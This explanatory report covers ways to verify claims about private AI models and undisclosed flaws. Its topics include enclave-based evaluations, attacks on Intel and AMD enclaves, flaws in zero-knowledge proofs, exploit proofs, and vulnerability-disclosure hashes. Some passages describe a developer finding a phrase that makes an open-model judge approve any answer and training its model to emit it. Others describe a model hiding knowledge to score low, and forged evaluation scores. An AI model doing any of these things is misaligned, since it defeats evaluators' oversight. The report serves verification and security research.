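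One alternative is to put the judge in the enclave too. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a prototype in which an open model does the judging. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the judge's instructions, its steps and what it may release, then send their encrypted data. The plan can limit the output to a single bit, such as yes or no. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so the judge can't release more even if someone tricks it. In the pathogen case, the question might be whether at least 45 of the 50 answers match the biologists' key.

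Because the judge is an open model, either side can download a copy and practice on it. A developer could search for a phrase that makes the judge approve any answer, then train its own model to include that phrase in its answers. The post suggests choosing the judge at random from several models at the last moment, since one phrase is unlikely to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter to catch such tricks. If the judge wrongly flags something, the other side can appeal by giving the judge more evidence, also inside the enclave.

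None of this is ready for a real dispute. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and no hostile user has tried to break it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes experiments on an H100 with a similar system, which lets people ask questions about private documents while a separate small model monitors and paraphrases text. The experiments use standard reading-comprehension questions, which are much easier to judge than a laboratory protocol. A general-purpose judge might recognize that an answer is about pathogens without being able to tell whether the method would work.

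### Letting evaluators see inside the model

A low score could mean that the model has learned to hide its knowledge, no matter who judges the answers. Evaluators could investigate this by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For instance, they could look for signs that the model recognizes the right answer while giving a wrong one.

Developers rarely allow this. Hurel and colleagues held workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Their report, which Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including model theft and accidental exposure. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes testing at the developer's site as the best arrangement but not yet feasible,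 so it looks at how to make remote access safe.

A model's activations can reveal its weights. Suppose one part of a layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix. An evaluator who records the input and output of that step for 4,096 sufficiently different texts has enough equations to solve for the whole matrix. The enclave therefore has to limit how much data the evaluator takes out, as well as keep the weights inside.

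*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, combines an enclave with a standard interface and a controlled exit. The interface would let evaluators request certain internal signals without seeing the weights, and the exit would limit what leaves the enclave. According to the proposal, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

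Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried out part of a similar design. Its version would let evaluators do four things:

- record activations;
- change activations and see how the model's behavior changes;
- see which expert sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token;
- measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report on the trial, which used enclaves from their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs and read its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute. The trial showed that existing tools for studying activations can run in an enclave on a very large model, but it protected no real secrets because GLM's weights are public.

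Enclave mode slowed GLM by 6.7% in ordinary use, but by 33.4% when the tool was reading activations. The difference comes from how the main processor controls the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of small operations. Normally the software records the sequence once, and the processor then starts it with a single instruction for each token. The tool runs small pieces of code between layers. A recording would skip them, so the tool has to turn recording off. The processor then sends the instructions one by one, and in enclave mode all this traffic between the two chips must be encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues that also identified data transfer between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead.

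These percentages exclude the delay the tool adds even without an enclave. In more detailed timings, apparently for a different model, a run that took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in enclave mode. Reading activations in an enclave therefore took nearly five times as long as ordinary use, mostly because of the tool. That delay is acceptable for an occasional evaluation. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that turning off recording only for the layers under study would reduce it.

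### Models spread over many machines

The Gemini pilot used a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. The largest models have up to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights would need at least 25 such GPUs, which would require four eight-GPU machines, plus memory for the text it is processing.

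The trial with GLM shows that one machine with eight GPUs can work as an enclave. With more machines, the verifier has to check an attestation for every processor and GPU, because a single device with a false attestation could leak its share of the weights or prompts. The machines also have to encrypt the data they exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that encrypts data sent over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. A GPU on this hardware releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation has passed. *Double Blind Evals* names a cluster of many machines with encrypted connections as the next milestone.

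Encryption hides the content of messages between GPUs but not their timing or size, which may reveal details of the model's architecture. The organizers of the 2024 pilot asked for research on this leakage before anyone uses large clusters. They also raised more mundane questions, such as how to track the progress of a long test and who pays for it.

*Double Blind Evals* describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck to joint testing, ahead of computing overhead. Its long-term goal is something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people examine the certificates. That would help with routine tests, but not with an evaluator whom the developer refuses to work with. Under OpenMined's procedure, the developer can reject any test, and Beers and Toner suggest legislation to require cooperation with important research.

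## What attackers have broken

Both double-blind pilots relied on processors to keep their signing keys secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the enclaves of Intel and AMD server processors, and two of the attacks extracted keys that Intel machines use for attestation. All three require someone to open the server, but in 2026 other researchers broke AMD's enclaves with software alone.

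### Three physical attacks

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. It lets an attacker watch or redirect the traffic between processor and memory. The processor encrypts that traffic, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a shared weakness. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes.

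Suppose an enclave writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer can't decrypt the values but can see when one repeats, and after learning what an encrypted "yes" looks like, can recognize it from then on. A signing key can leak in the same way, because the processor looks up entries in a table as it signs, and the order of the lookups depends on the key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recognized the entries by their encrypted form and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

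Intel's earlier enclaves, on ordinary PCs, did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

WireTap targeted SGX, Intel's older type of enclave, on servers with DDR4 memory. The attackers built their device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM also works on DDR4 machines, but it redirects memory addresses instead of only observing memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM device costs under $50 and that the attack affects both SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's system for protecting whole virtual machines.

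TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons. They took the key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of a company that uses enclaves, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for WireTap. It also describes a forged TDX report that received the highest trust rating from Intel's verification even though its software hashes were nonsense.

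On AMD's latest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. They also presented a GPU attestation from another computer as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's chip, and then ran GPU work with no enclave protection while every check passed.

| Attack | Products | Access | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
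| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | physical, under $1,000 | attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | physical, under $50 | access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, DDR5 | physical, under $1,000 | attestation key |
| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | physical, under $1,000 | a key from inside a virtual machine |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | host software | access to protected memory, forged reports |
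| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | host software | the secret behind the attestation keys |
| Staleus | AMD SEV-SNP | host software | access to protected memory |

### What the vendors promise

Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from their promises. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors: third-generation Xeon for the two DDR4 attacks, and fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 for TEE.fail. It also repeats that physical interposers are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption with an update. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to researchers whose attack needed access to the motherboard.

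AMD treats attacks from the machine's own software differently. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports that AMD released fixes after researchers found that a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, could corrupt a protected virtual machine. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack on the security processor, the small separate processor that signs attestations. AMD released a patch even though it called this attack out of scope too.

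*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, with interposers on DDR memory as an example, and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. NVIDIA can meet this goal for the connection between processor and GPU, where the encryption changes with every message, so a repeated message looks different each time. But the paper leaves protection of the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD, which don't promise to protect against basic physical attacks.

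*CloakLM* (2026) reports that model weights are unencrypted in GPU memory because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long. The GPU controls which software can read them. Tapping this memory should be much harder than tapping a memory module in a socket because it is inside the GPU's package. H100-generation machines with eight GPUs also leave the data passing between the GPUs unencrypted, unlike the newer Blackwell machines.

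### Attacks that need no physical access

An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network. The motherboard's startup firmware, which AMD's security model treats as untrusted, configures part of the routing on this network. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes while that processor was setting up the table that guards protected memory, leaving the table ineffective. Whoever controlled the host could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the flaw. *Staleus* (2026) describes another way for a malicious hypervisor to get the same access to a fully attested machine.

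Schlüter and colleagues focused on AMD because Intel does not document the equivalent checks. The absence of Intel from the table's software attacks is therefore only weak evidence that Intel's enclaves are safer.

BadFuse defeats the safeguard that stops an AMD machine from hiding outdated firmware. The processor derives a signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, with fewer hashes for newer versions. Old firmware holds a value that has been hashed more times, so it would have to reverse the hash to find a newer key, but an attacker who has the seed can derive every key.

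Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained that seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They loaded an old firmware version with a known flaw, then exploited the chip's secret storage, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. The attacker has to control the host and its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely. AMD acknowledged the firmware flaw and published a security brief about it in May 2026. For a hazardous finding, verifiers would do best to reject all Milan processors.

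### When the prover owns the machine

Excluding physical attacks, as the vendors do, makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, who worries about rogue software and curious administrators. The cloud company has guards who would notice someone soldering in the server room. But when a developer proves a claim about its own model on its own servers, the guards work for the developer, which has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

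If the developer in the pathogen case had a stolen attestation key, it could sign a report that lists the hashes of the agreed test software but contains the developer's own public key. The report would pass the biologists' checks, and they would encrypt their questions with that key. The developer could then read the questions, make up a score and sign that too. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, say an attacker can "provide you with incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process."

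An attacker could forge a high or low score, so claims that a model is safe are as exposed as claims that it is dangerous. If a public log shows the hash of a developer's model, a competitor or anyone else with a stolen key could sign a report giving that model an alarming score. Requiring the developer and the evaluator to also sign each result would prevent this, but it would not prevent a forgery by the developer.

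Someone with physical access to an affected processor can therefore cheat without colluding with its manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the scheme fails if a chip's secrets leak. In the Gemini pilot, which ran in Google's own data center, a deliberate attack would have required several employees to cooperate and keep quiet, a real but non-cryptographic obstacle.

Some newer designs for AI still leave this threat out. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, excludes interposers and swapped GPUs from its threat model. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a scheme for auditing private software, does warn that a developer who hosts the audit could forge certificates, while a malicious host could steal the developer's secrets. It recommends a third-party host with no reason to do either.

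### Remedies

A lasting fix requires new processors whose memory encryption gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data. Until those processors are available, security depends more on who keeps the machine than on which chip it uses.

An attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, so it can't show that the machine is hosted by a large cloud company, the obvious neutral host. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a remote verifier can't even tell whether the attestation reports come from the same place as the machine it is connected to. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives an example from Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and anyone can run it on a similar server in a basement. In the standard form of attestation, that server's report looks the same as one from Google's data center.

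The host therefore has to vouch for the machine separately. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature to the attestation, and so does Google's more restricted Confidential Space service, which the Gemini pilot used. Intel has published a standard for such endorsements but had not released the tools when *Physical integrity* appeared. Alternatively, groups of companies have started keeping lists of individual processors that witnesses have seen in a secure location. Checking processors one at a time is slow, but that hardly matters for a single important test, since the biologists could send someone to look at the machine.

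Whether a cloud host is neutral also depends on who is checking the claim. The US government can demand records from an American cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer, and issued more than 11,000 such orders in 2023. A foreign government checking an American developer's claim might reasonably object to an American host.

If the verifier supplied the hardware instead, the developer could not use it to fake a result, but the verifier could use an interposer to try to steal the weights. One possible compromise, based on the isolated computer cluster that Shavit proposed for checking training logs, is for both sides to buy the machine together, choose it at random from ordinary stock and keep it in a sealed room that neither can enter alone. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals.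 For an enclave, the seal has to reveal even a short visit, because the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

Running the test on enclaves from several vendors makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking any one enclave, and the chances are independent. If outsiders accept a score only when three enclaves agree, the chance of a forged score falls to 1 in 8,000. But each enclave holds the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 5% to 14%. The chances are probably not independent either, since the same equipment worked against both Intel and AMD. For questions about pathogens, one machine in joint custody seems better than three in the developer's data center.

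### Flaws in proof systems

An attacker can forge a zero-knowledge proof without physical access to a server, but must find a mistake in the mathematics, in an assumption behind it, or in the program.

The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with a mathematical flaw in its proof system. The system came from a published paper that had changed an earlier design without giving a full security proof for the new version. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered that the paper's setup procedure published values that should have stayed secret. Anyone who noticed could have used them to create unlimited counterfeit coins. Because the mistake was in the paper, code that followed it exactly would have had the same flaw.

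The security theorem for the Fiat-Shamir method assumes a truly random hash function. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which this assumption fails, but they had designed them to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a standard protocol, which uses sumcheck to work backward through a computation layer by layer, much as provers for language models do.

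For any hash function, attackers could construct a program and prove that it gave an output it does not give. The program computes the protocol's own hash, so it can predict the challenge and produce an error that the challenge won't expose. Attackers could also rewrite any existing program so that it behaved exactly as before but had a valid proof of whatever false output they chose.

The theorem still holds, but no real hash function satisfies its assumption for every program. In this attack the forger chooses the program, so the biologists should choose the scoring program and the model's architecture themselves, and check that neither contains the protocol's hash function. This is a sensible precaution but not a guarantee, because the developer still chooses the weights, which also affect the computation.

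Most known flaws are in programs. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) catalogs 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use short zero-knowledge proofs, mainly from security audits. Most were in the equations programmers wrote to describe the computation, and the usual mistake was leaving one out. In the earlier division example, if the programmer forgets to check the remainder against the table, a prover can claim 61 instead of 62 and the verifier will still accept the proof.

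Another common mistake is to leave something out of the Fiat-Shamir hash. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 75 open-source implementations and found 36 with this fault. In the small sumcheck example, a prover who claimed 18 instead of 17 had to send a false line before learning that the challenge was 10. If the program leaves that line out of the hash, the prover knows the challenge before choosing the line. It can send 56*X* + 78, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 18 modulo 97 and whose value at 10 is 56, the same as the true line's. Everything it sends afterward is true, so the verifier accepts the false claim.

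The zkLLM code that accepted proofs with altered weights also had a program flaw. So did the software behind a 2026 proof about a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, and outsiders forged that proof. Honest programmers can introduce such flaws, and an auditor can look for them before the test if the developer publishes the code. Computer-checked proofs about the verifier, like the one for FlashProve, reduce the risk further.

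### Finding a forgery afterwards

To exploit an enclave, an attacker needs physical access to one genuine chip or control of the host software on a vulnerable AMD machine. Anyone who knows about a flaw in a proof system can exploit it from anywhere, often at almost no cost. But if the verifier's code is public, honest researchers can find the flaw as easily as attackers can. Intel and AMD keep their lowest layers of software secret, so fewer people can check them.

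A forged attestation is very hard to detect later because it was made with the right key, so the signature is valid. If the manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key, but this casts doubt on every report from that machine, including the honest ones. A public log with reliable dates would protect reports made before the theft, if anyone could establish when the theft happened. By the time a report is in doubt, the enclave has erased its memory, so the only way to recheck the result is to run the test again.

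Anyone can save a proof and recheck it later. If the flaw was a missing check in the verifier, a corrected verifier can reject old forgeries, provided the proofs contain everything the new check needs. Rechecking doesn't help if the equations themselves were incomplete, because a proof of an incomplete set doesn't show whether the missing equation held, and zero knowledge prevents anyone from looking at the hidden data. Similarly, the company behind Zcash found no sign of counterfeiting but could not rule it out by inspecting the transactions, because they were private.

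Even then, an honest developer can repair the damage by making a new proof from the same commitments, if it has kept the data. This approach could also protect an enclave test. Before the test, the developer would publish a commitment to the weights, and the biologists would publish one to the questions. The enclave would publish a commitment to the replies. If someone later broke that type of chip, the developer could prove the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which would take perhaps a few hundred GPU-hours. The developer would have to run a whole-number version of the model in the enclave from the start, so that the replies could be reproduced exactly. The biologists would also have to show the developer their questions for the proof, and could not use them again.

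## Proving that an undisclosed software flaw exists

A computer can check many software flaws by itself, whereas judging whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous takes a biologist. If a video player writes outside its allotted memory whenever it opens a certain file, anyone with the file can open it in the player and see this happen. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions tools that detect such memory errors automatically. With these tools, an earlier Claude model found 112 bugs in Firefox, all of which turned out to be real.

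Someone who has an input that triggers a flaw in a public program can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it does, while keeping the input secret. The proof requires an exact statement of what counts as triggering the flaw, and some flaws are harder to state than others. For example, a memory checker would not detect that a login page had admitted the wrong person, so someone first has to write down the rule the page broke.

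A vendor may ignore a flaw that a researcher reports privately, but publishing the details to force a repair also shows attackers how to use the flaw. With a proof that the flaw exists, the researcher could warn the public and keep the method secret.

### Turning an exploit into a proof

An exploit is an input that uses a flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* describes the basic method:

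1. The prover and verifier agree on the program and on what counts as success, for instance that the processor reaches a forbidden instruction.
2. The prover runs the program on the secret exploit and records the state of the processor after every instruction.
3. The prover shows in zero knowledge that each state follows from the one before, and that the run meets the condition for success.

The proof system needs the processor's rules as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. The circuit for each step has to handle every instruction the processor supports, even though only one runs, because a smaller circuit would reveal which one.

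Memory is a bigger problem because if each step's circuit included all the memory, a run of 100 instructions on a machine with 50 MB would need a circuit of at least 5 GB. The prover instead supplies a second copy of the record, sorted by memory address and then by time. If the program stores 7 at address 12 in step 3 and next reads that address in step 9, the two entries are neighbors in the sorted copy, so one comparison shows whether the program read back 7. Another part of the circuit checks that both copies contain the same entries.

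### The SIEVE demonstrations

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for much of this work through its SIEVE (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation) program. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) presents the first results from two companies.

Trail of Bits worked on proofs of flaws in software for the MSP430, a small processor found in many embedded devices. Its statements were between 86 MB and 1.1 GB, and checking them took 23 to 256 seconds on a desktop PC. In one demonstration, the team proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. The team's proofs also covered many common kinds of attack, including ones that bypass standard memory protections.

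Exploits are much harder to prove for ordinary computers. Trail of Bits estimated that one step of a simple processor takes a circuit of 1,000 to 10,000 gates, and that one step of x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, might take 100,000. At that size, an exploit lasting 10,000 instructions would need a proof of 48 GB. The team planned to shrink the circuit by including only the instructions that the program under test uses.

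Galois, the other company, proved that a known memory flaw exists in grit, a tool that converts images for the Game Boy Advance console. Its prototype convinced a verifier in about eight minutes, but it worked only on programs that used a restricted set of language features.

### Cheesecloth

Galois and a researcher at Columbia University then built a more general tool. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, describe a compiler that turns programs written in C, C++ or Rust into circuits for such proofs. They tested it on three flaws that were already public:

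| Program | Instructions in the program | Steps in the proved run | Multiplication gates | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grit | 3,000 | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 min 40 s |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 24,000 | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 h 22 min |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 h 45 min |

The OpenSSL proof covered about ten steps per second on a server with 128 processor cores, and the two sides exchanged 460 GB of data. Attacks that overload a server would take far longer to prove. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*, James Parker, one of the tool's developers, says such an attack could last 10 trillion processor cycles, and proving each cycle individually would take tens or even hundreds of years. The team is trying to condense these long runs by calculating with symbols instead of specific values.

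The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which became public in 2014. A client could ask a server to repeat a short message and lie about the message's length. If the client sent 5 characters but claimed 500, the server returned the 5 characters and the next 495 from its memory, which might include another user's password.

The proof has to show that secret data escaped, because this attack doesn't make the server crash or write where it shouldn't. Cuéllar and colleagues label each password with the connection it belongs to, and the label stays with the password as the server copies it. A password has leaked if the server sends it over a different connection. Ordinary leak detectors also raise an alarm when a leak is merely possible, so an alarm doesn't prove to a verifier that a leak exists. Cheesecloth's rules never report a false leak, though they can miss a real one.

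For memory errors, the prover may choose where the program places its data, because a stray write is detectable only if it lands outside every valid region. Further checks prevent cheating, such as placing two pieces of data in the same spot. The proof shows only that the program can go out of bounds, which doesn't mean an attacker could take over a real computer. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that writes a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit. A valid proof of this flaw might cause more alarm than the flaw deserves.

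### What the statement gives away

The verifier learns the program, its version, the type of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps. In the Heartbleed case, the verifier also learned that the server leaked the data using only simple copying instructions, but not that the repeat-a-message feature was involved.

A proof takes less computation if it reveals more. An earlier system, vRAM, uses much smaller circuits but reveals every instruction that ran, which would show an attacker where the flaw is. Cheesecloth prepares small circuits for individual stretches of code and hides the order in which the run uses them. It also lets both sides agree to treat some inputs as public, such as configuration settings. This cut the OpenSSL proof from 25 million steps to 1.3 million, but it reveals to the verifier that the exploit doesn't depend on secret settings.

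Cuéllar and colleagues divided FFmpeg's code for handling GIF images into phases by hand to make the proof smaller. Anyone who saw the divided program would presumably look for the flaw in the GIF code. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a formal way to measure how much such statements reveal, and they call for research on this.

Hints like these are more useful to attackers now than they were in 2023. Carlini and colleagues report that several hundred runs of Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, costing about $10,000 in total, found several important flaws. They told each copy of the model to focus on a different file. An attacker with a similar model who knew which part of the program to search could skip much of that work.

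### Why vendors have not adopted the proofs

No software vendor or bug-bounty scheme (a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) appears to accept such proofs. Trail of Bits had hoped that companies would use them to define exactly which exploits earn a reward. In 2021, SC Media's *DARPA moves forward in quest for zero-knowledge proofs for vulnerability disclosure* described the biggest obstacle as explaining the proofs to the people they are meant to convince. Josh Baron, who led SIEVE, said that laypeople usually doubted that such proofs were scientifically possible.

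Vendors also have little need for a proof, because they can't fix a flaw without the details, and once they have the exploit, they can run it. The proof would be more useful to customers or regulators, who shouldn't receive the exploit. But Cheesecloth's tests used an interactive protocol, which convinces only the verifier who takes part, so a vendor could check the proof for 37 hours and still deny the flaw in public. Cheesecloth produces circuits in standard formats, so researchers could pair it with a Fiat-Shamir proof that anyone can check, but they would have to find one that can handle 17 billion gates.

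### Anthropic's hashes

In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to convince people that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws, but more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues therefore published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and exploits. The documents concern targets including web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the vendor.

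Each hash is a commitment, so it shows that the document existed when the hash appeared and has not changed since. The date is less secure because Anthropic controls the web page, and outsiders have to rely on copies that other people saved.

As with any commitment, the contents may be false, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files could even be empty. Once the document is revealed, anyone can try the exploit on an unpatched copy of the software. But a working exploit wouldn't show that Mythos Preview wrote it, because a human expert could have written the same file, and the post was mainly about the model's ability.

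A proof made with Cheesecloth would have been convincing immediately, but the tool probably couldn't have handled many of these exploits. It doesn't support programs in which several threads use memory at once, and some of the model's Linux exploits depend on the timing between threads. At ten steps per second, an exploit lasting a billion steps would also take about three years to prove. Hashing takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require Anthropic to name the program.

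On July 17, 2026, the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. One of the sealed reports was about a cryptography library flaw that had become public on the day of the post. The deadline for any flaw reported by April 7 was August 20, and it is unclear whether Anthropic met it.

### What the opened entries contain

Anthropic has opened many other commitments in the public ledger it launched on May 22. By the launch, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. Anthropic says the total had reached 5,087 by November 2, and that maintainers had patched at least 629 of those flaws. It computes the ledger's hashes from a standard form with fields such as the project, a description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Revealing one of these forms doesn't open any of the April hashes, because Anthropic made those from different documents.

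Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, has reviewed the ledger twice. In June, Garrity counted 27 fixed flaws and ten sealed ones that were past Anthropic's 90-day limit (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). After a large update in late summer, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws among 2,736 entries (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The number of entries with public details was probably close to 202, or about 7% of the total, because Anthropic reveals the details only when the disclosure period ends.

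Anyone can check an open entry against its hash, but Garrity compared only totals and dates, and no outsider appears to have published a systematic check of the hashes.

How informative a matching hash is depends on the form that was hashed. The form in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026) is useful because it names the faulty register and explains how an invalid value causes a write outside the allotted memory. Trail of Bits, which had worked on proofs that undisclosed flaws exist, confirmed this flaw as an ordinary outside reviewer. Anthropic opened the entry 130 days after reporting the flaw, within the 135 days it had promised for the April documents.

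By contrast, the form in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) is nearly empty. Its title is "nsfd one", and the fields for the description, location and technical details are blank. The same page has a detailed account of a flaw in Linux, but the hash doesn't cover that account, so Anthropic could have written it at any time. The commitment is dated May 8, two months after the patch came out. The flaw seems to be real, but the evidence for this is the public patch.

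Anthropic notes that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. The first entry above has a commitment date of April 9, but the ledger did not exist until May 22, so outsiders can't use the hash to confirm the earlier date. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic could fix the problem with dates by sending each new hash to an independent public log on the day it makes the hash.

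Outsiders will never be able to inspect some entries. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than the number of fixed flaws. A withdrawal doesn't always mean the flaw was imaginary, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone else has already reported the flaw or when an edit to the form produces a new hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, outsiders see only the hash and the date. They can't tell a harmless edit from a mistaken finding, so they can't use the ledger to work out how often the model was wrong.

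The maintainers who receive the reports can judge the findings better. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Maintainers also tend to rate the real flaws as less serious than the model does. According to Garrity, among entries with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

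## The 2026 proof of a secret attack on elliptic-curve cryptography

On March 30, 2026, Google Quantum AI used a zero-knowledge proof for a secret result, whereas the flaws that Cheesecloth's developers proved were already public. The group announced a way to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer computing resources, and published a proof that the method existed without revealing it. Within about two months, one outsider had forged a proof with better figures and another had independently worked out a similar method.

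### What Google claimed

Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. A simple rule combines any two points on the curve into a third, called their sum. A user picks a secret number *k* as a private key and adds together *k* copies of a fixed point *G* to get the public key. Shortcuts make this fast, but the best known way to recover *k* from the public key on an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> additions. Anyone who found *k* could spend the user's coins.

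Shor's algorithm would find *k* quickly on a large enough quantum computer. Nobody has built one yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They count logical qubits (error-corrected units of memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits) and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs needed either about 200 million gates on more than 2,200 qubits, or over 100 billion gates on 1,100 qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the faster version in 18 minutes. If it did the first half of the work in advance,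 it would need about 9 minutes once it had the public key. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes intercept a payment.

Google's researchers had published their earlier code-breaking circuits in full. This time they worried that a detailed design would help attackers, since replacing the cryptography in a cryptocurrency takes years. But if they said nothing, owners might overestimate how much time they had. An unsupported warning could also do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. In Babbush and Neven (2026), *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google said it had consulted the US government. It also urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs in the same way.

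### What the proof covers

The proof covers the most computationally demanding part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. An ordinary computer can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google's belong to a restricted class that the team calls "kickmix". On a single definite input, these circuits behave much like ordinary logic, so an ordinary program can test them one input at a time.

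Google wrote a program to do this and ran it in SP1, a zkVM. The program takes the secret circuit as its input and does four things:

1. It hashes the circuit and publishes the hash as a commitment.
2. It uses a second hash function to expand the circuit's own bytes into 9,024 test inputs.
3. It runs the circuit on each input, compares the result with the correct sum, and counts the Toffoli gates.
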